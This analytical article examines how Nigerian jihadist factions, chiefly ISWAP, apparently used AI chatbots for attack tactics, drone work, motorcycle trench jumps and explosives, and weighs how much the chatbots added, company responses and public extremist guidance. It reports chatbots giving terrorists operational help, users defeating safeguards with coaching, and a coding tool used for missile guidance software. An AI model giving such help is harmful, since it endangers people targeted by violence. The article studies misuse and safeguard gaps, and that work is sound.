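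Some of the advice was about tactics. One former fighter recalled sending 200 men on an attack and losing 60. He said the group learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. If he is right, AI reduced the group's losses, and outsiders would find that reduction almost impossible to detect.

The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISWAP members asked a chatbot how to jump motorcycles over the trenches that the Nigerian army had dug around its bases. They had seen motorcycles jump over gaps in a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A former member said they could clear the trench the next time they attacked.

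A former commander told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The motorcycle training casts doubt on that claim. The chatbot's explanation of the jump may have been correct, but riders still had to learn by practising, and more than twice as many died as succeeded. Fighters also died in experiments with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich doesn't know whether the instructions were wrong or the fighters carried them out badly. Members knew that chatbots sometimes produce false information, and thought a shortage of technical experts was their main obstacle to using AI better.

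### How much the chatbots added

Juelich's interviewees gave their own opinions of what had helped Boko Haram. She did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The interviewees might have exaggerated to seem important, or credited a chatbot with a skill that came mostly from practice. They were also recalling conversations that were often more than a year old.

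Even an honest commander would struggle to isolate the effect of AI, because the group was also receiving foreign trainers and gaining experience, as Juelich acknowledges. Her strongest claim about uplift is that AI played a crucial role in ISWAP's armed drones. The faction had experimented for a long time, searched the internet and received foreign help, but interviewees said a chatbot's specific answers finally made the difference.

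That account at least allows a comparison with other sources, because the fighters had already tried them. But people tend to credit the last source they consulted before succeeding, even when they learned most of what they needed from earlier ones. Fighters can also learn the skill from other people. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University, says the Somali group al-Shabaab learned about drones from the Houthis in Yemen, and that the members who trained there are now teaching others.

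Outside experts mostly expect modest gains. Bacon speaks of improvements of 5% or 10%, perhaps 20%, in some activities of some groups, though these figures are impressions, not measurements. Graig Klein, in Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), calls AI a "force multiplier" for abilities that groups already have. Juelich agrees that the gains so far are mostly in efficiency, but she thinks they can accumulate until a group solves a technical problem it couldn't solve before. She points out that drones were new to ISWAP even though others had already used them in warfare.

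Juelich also asked about weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. Some former members said the group had considered them, and a few were open to the idea, but neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. She writes that the group's use of AI "remains conventional". The interviews are evidence of interest in such weapons, but they don't show whether a chatbot could help the group build one.

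### How the companies replied

Juelich briefed Google and Anthropic before publication. In The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, a Google spokesman said that the company's experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Companies also said that their safeguards had improved since the period she studied, and that some of the requests, such as one about jumping a motorcycle, had legitimate uses.

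Google's reply is a useful check on the fighters' enthusiasm, because people can overrate answers that sound confident. But the reply covers only Gemini, and the fighters also used five other chatbots. Even a vague answer may be enough for an engineer who already understands most of a problem. The reply would be more convincing if independent experts could examine the same responses.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave more general replies in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). OpenAI said it prohibits terrorist activity and can disable accounts and work with the police. Anthropic said its safeguards are built to refuse requests about attack planning and explosives, and that no company can counter such threats alone. Neither company said in these replies how well its safeguards had worked in Nigeria.

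The companies' point about newer safeguards is fair, and Juelich didn't test whether the fighters' methods would work now. She answers that people still defeat the safeguards on the latest models, as the American auditors did in 2026. She also objects that companies test their products against isolated users, whereas Boko Haram's users had coaches and shared what they learned. She thinks one company's strict safeguards achieve little if another company's chatbot will answer.

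### What groups and their supporters say in public

Extremists' public writings are less alarming. In 2023 the Islamic State issued a guide to using generative AI securely, according to The Soufan Center's *Terrorist Groups Looking to AI to Enhance Propaganda and Recruitment Efforts* (2024). In April 2025 one of its media arms published another guide, "A Guide to AI Tools and Their Dangers", in English and Arabic. In it, the media arm expressed deep concern about the personal data that AI services collect, according to BISI's *ISIS’s Adoption of Generative AI Tools*.

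These warnings fit the practice Juelich describes, even though they may look like reluctance to use AI. An organization worried about what chatbot companies record would naturally tell ordinary followers to be careful, while giving a few trusted commanders encrypted laptops and professional help.

Supporters of jihadist groups disagree about whether AI is acceptable. Juelich describes an argument on jihadist forums in which some called it un-Islamic because companies had trained it on Western voices and faces. But researchers from Tech Against Terrorism infiltrated a forum where Islamic State sympathizers taught one another to use AI. Unofficial media outlets generally adopted AI before the groups themselves did, though Islamic State Khorasan, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, is a partial exception.

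Bacon attributes that exception to the group's ambitions. Islamic State Khorasan wants to expand and uses AI to produce propaganda in new languages. Al-Shabaab already publishes in Somali, Swahili, Arabic and English, and its media operation works well without AI. Both are established organizations with access to the same tools, so availability alone can't explain why their use of AI differs.

Researchers who monitor extremist material can read only the channels they manage to enter, and those channels exist mainly to publish and discuss propaganda. Juelich thinks this is one reason AI propaganda gets more attention than it deserves. Her own interviews have the opposite bias, because she sought out people who had planned attacks and repaired weapons.

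### Could the real use be hidden?

In May 2026, two months before Juelich published her report, the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer said that jihadists seem to use AI tools little because they have little need for them. That is hard to reconcile with units of 20 people and imported trainers, unless most of the use went unseen.

In June 2025 an article for GNET described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging, "with little sophistication". Its example from ISWAP, in Nigeria, was that the group edited videos and written messages with AI. If Juelich's interviewees are right, ISWAP had by then been training commanders to use chatbots for about two years. Both accounts could be accurate, because researchers can see edited videos online but not a chatbot conversation about a captured weapon.

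AI companies can also see uses of their models that outside researchers would not find by reading a group's propaganda. Anthropic reported that Houthi forces had used its coding tool to write missile guidance software, according to קאהאן (2026), in *כך הפכו צ'אטבוטי ה-AI לחלק ממאגר הנשק של הטרור האיסלמי*.

It is risky to assume that every group is hiding its use of AI, though, because silence could equally mean that a group doesn't use it. Al-Shabaab seems to lag behind the Nigerian factions in using AI, and Bacon gives practical reasons. The group is still learning to use drones, and mature organizations struggle to adopt two new technologies at once. American air strikes have also made it wary of phones and the internet. Somalia's government has gained more from AI than al-Shabaab has. It uses cameras across Mogadishu to track vehicles and drivers, which Bacon says has greatly reduced the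 group's ability to set off car bombs. She warns that the government could use the same system against its political opponents.

Hegghammer's explanation may therefore hold for some groups and some tasks. Al-Shabaab had little need of AI for propaganda, but ISWAP needed help understanding captured equipment, and its human experts were often far away. If so, groups use AI most where they have little expertise of their own.

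Better evidence would have to come from inside the groups. Researchers could ask defectors elsewhere the same questions Juelich asked, and armies could examine captured laptops. Companies could look for the accounts that the Nigerian units used. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, wants a center where governments and AI companies would pool such information, because each now has only part of it.

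### Why a group may gain more than a novice

Jonathan Hall, Britain's reviewer of terrorism laws, thinks chatbots are likely to matter more to lone attackers than to organized groups, Computer Weekly reports. That fits the fact that lone attackers start with less help than groups do and often have nobody else to ask.

But advice is more useful to people who can act on it. ISWAP had specialists who could spot some of the chatbots' mistakes, money for several subscriptions, stocks of weapons, and territory where its members could practice. It could also survive failures that would have ended a lone attacker's plot, such as crashing his only motorcycle or injuring himself with his only device, and then report the problem to a chatbot and try again.

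If a technique works in 5% of attempts and a chatbot's advice raises this to 10% (both figures are invented), someone who can try only once gains five percentage points. A group that can make ten attempts raises its chance of at least one success from 40% to 65%, a gain of 25 points. But the lone attacker gains more in relative terms, because his chance doubles, so Hall's view and the opposite one can both be reasonable.

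A group that can keep trying indefinitely would eventually succeed without any advice. In this example, the chatbot would reduce the average number of attempts from 20 to ten. The former fighters described similar benefits, mostly quicker answers and fewer of their own men killed.

Units also preserve what they learn. When a specialist dies, a faction with several trained operators, shared accounts and a routine for passing on answers should lose less than the Islamic State did when it lost its car-bomb engineers at Mosul. But these advantages depend on having somewhere safe to work, and a solar-powered room full of laptops is much harder to maintain under an air campaign like the one al-Shabaab faces.
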